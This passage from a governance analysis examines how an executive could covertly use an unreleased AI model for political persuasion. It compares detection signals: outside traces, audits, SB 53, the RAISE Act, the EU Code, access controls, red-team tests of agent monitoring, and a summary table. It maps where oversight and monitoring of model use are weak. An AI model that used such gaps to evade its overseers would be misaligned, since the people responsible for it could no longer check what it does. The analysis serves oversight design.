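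But they may not know there is anything to report. An advertising buyer sees an advertisement, an accountant sees an invoice and a lobbyist receives a well-written briefing. They may not know that an unreleased model planned the campaign or that the company kept a danger out of the briefing. Lobbying and advertising are also normal at a large company, so q could be much lower for these people than for an engineer who has seen the executive's prompts.

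AI can also do some of their work, as it did in the Iranian influence operations. The reply is therefore strongest for a persuasion campaign that buys advertising or employs local agents, and weakest when the executive asks for advice and acts on it himself.

### What outsiders can notice

Social media platforms can look for accounts that act together, election authorities can examine political spending, and journalists can ask who met whom. They don't need the AI company's permission, and the executive has no authority over them. This independence is an advantage over access lists and staff interviews, although a platform owned by the same company would have much less of it.

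OpenAI's first clue to the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi in 2026 came from a user's requests to ChatGPT. Matching posts online then confirmed that the campaign was real. If the user had worked with an unlogged model, investigators would have had to start from the posts, which hardly anyone had noticed.

Money may be easier to trace. At Chen and colleagues' prices, a million conversations would cost about $2.4 million to $3.7 million, more than 100 times the computing bill of about $22,000, and the advertising platform would have a record of most of that spending. Baker and colleagues' supplementary methods include financial audits, which check whether a company's cash flows add up. Staff could forge the documents, but this would be riskier if colleagues could report them. An audit of the AI company would miss payments from the executive's own money or from a political ally. There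 would also be little spending to audit if he slanted the company's own chatbot, because it already has an audience.

Evidence of a campaign doesn't necessarily reveal which model helped with it. The executive's advertisements would look much the same whether a person, a public chatbot or an unreleased model had written them. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that the effects of forbidden AI use may become publicly visible only after the harm has happened, and that it may be hard to tell quickly whether AI caused them.

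Private advice may leave no trace outside the company. For example, the model might identify the one committee member whose vote could block a bill and suggest an argument that would persuade her. The executive then makes that argument himself over dinner. A lobbying register might record the meeting, but he could have held the same meeting without any advice. An outsider would have to notice that his decisions had become unusually good, and a better political consultant could also explain the improvement.

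### What the law requires

Two American states now regulate some internal use of AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Cal OES runs a secure portal for these summaries, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

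The executive's campaign would almost certainly fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
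- escape the control of its developer or user

A model that helps the executive mislead voters does none of these things, and he is overseeing it the whole time.

The law requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under this rule, a company would not have to report an executive who opened a helpful-only model without permission and used it to plan his campaign.

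SB 53 could still help indirectly. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders, and it must follow that framework. If the developer also promises there that several people will approve access to models without safeguards, ignoring that promise could break the law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer might avoid this by making only vague promises.

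The same applies to SB 53's whistleblower protection. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. A safety employee who reported that the executive had bypassed an approval rule in the framework would therefore have a good case for protection, even though the campaign is not a catastrophic risk. A lobbyist or advertising buyer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of the law. That law might not protect someone who reported a dangerous but legal campaign.

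Large developers must also give these safety employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to show a report to an officer or director accused in it. This is a useful safeguard against the executive, but colleagues who owe him their jobs may still see the report and tell him.

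As amended in 2026, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and has similar rules on internal use. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections and third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

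Kwon and Casper note that regulators in both states receive risk summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and that neither law provides for independent verification. A regulator who reads that access controls are adequate has no routine way to check. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies only to companies that sign it. According to the IAPS guide, signatories must describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing or overseeing other models, and must protect against insider threats. The Code also requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so it comes closer to covering the executive's campaign than either American law does. It says that a company shows a healthy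 risk culture when it doesn't retaliate against staff who report such risks to the authorities. Staff get legal protection from the EU's separate whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to people who report breaches of the act.

It is less certain how much of this applies to a model the company never releases. The IAPS guide says the AI Act doesn't explicitly state whether its duties to assess and reduce risk cover internal use. Kwon and Casper think the act probably covers a system a company puts into service for its own use, but the Code requires its detailed model reports only once a model goes on the market. A description of expected use would also probably omit any purpose the executive is hiding from his own company.

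### Means, motive and opportunity

The laws let companies decide most of what goes into a report on internal use. The IAPS guide is meant to fill this gap with questions about whether insiders have the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. A company has to argue only that internal use adds little to the risk from models and tools that are already public.

To assess means, the company compares its internal model with public ones. The guide recommends experiments and benchmarks on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but no test of political planning or persuasion by insiders, though its chapter on AI systems that misbehave by themselves mentions persuasion. A company could therefore truthfully report that its new model gives insiders little extra help with weapons, even if the model is far better than any public one at finding weaknesses in election law. To measure that difference,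 the company could give the same task to two groups of experienced campaign planners, one using the internal model and the other a public model, and have judges compare the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

Evidence about motive includes background checks, security violations and the number of people the company has flagged as possible risks. This evidence might identify a foreign agent or an employee with a grievance, though foreign agents are hard to catch, according to the guide. It would probably miss the executive, because wanting to influence AI regulation is part of his job and the staff who investigate insiders may work for him.

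Opportunity is the most useful part of the test for this case, because it covers access lists, logging and approval by several people. According to the guide, such evidence is strongest when the company regularly has people try to defeat its controls. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar test for insiders could check whether someone with an executive's authority can get staff to grant access without the required approvals.

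Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Companies would say who has access to internal models, which uses they prohibit and whether they log interactions. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get sensitive details. The proposal focuses on models that do important work inside the company, such as AI research, training and evaluation. Its examples of prohibited uses include changing a model's own weights and accessing customer data without supervision, but not political work. A company could add covert political influence to the list so that staff would have a clear rule to cite when they report the executive.

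The IAPS guide would keep its insider reports in a confidential annex because details of the controls could help someone evade them. Most employees would not see those details, but a senior executive may approve the annex before it goes to the regulator. The regulator should therefore be able to question the security staff without the executive's involvement.

### Comparing the signals

The table compares these signals with compute accounting and the other technical methods. "Private planning" means the executive asks an existing model for advice and reads it himself. The ratings are judgements that assume each method works as designed and that he can't alter its records. In the last column, even the best methods depend on a condition he may be able to avoid.

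| Signal | Large covert training | Small fine-tuning | Persuasion campaign | Private planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Strong, unless the run is very slow | Very weak | Very weak, unless it uses thousands of agents | Very weak |
| Power and chip sensors | Strong in tests | Fair, with a sensor on the right chip | Very weak | Very weak |
| Recording and re-running model runs | Fair, if taps surround the cluster | Fair, if a re-run reveals the changed weights | Strong if he hides the runs, weak if he declares them | Strong if he hides the runs and the verifier checks enough of them, weak if he declares them |
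| Use by account | Weak | Weak | Fair, if his normal use is low | Very weak |
| Log review | Fair, if logs cover the project | Fair, if logs cover training jobs | Fair, if the company logs his sessions | Fair, if the company logs his sessions |
| Access rules and joint approval | Fair | Strong, if they cover fine-tuning and weights | Strong for restricted models, none for public ones | Strong for restricted models, none for public ones |
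| Staff reports and interviews | Strong | Weak | Fair, if staff recognise the campaign | Very weak |
| Traces outside the company | Weak | Very weak | Fair, but often late | Very weak |
| Disclosure laws | Fair above 10²⁶ FLOP | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
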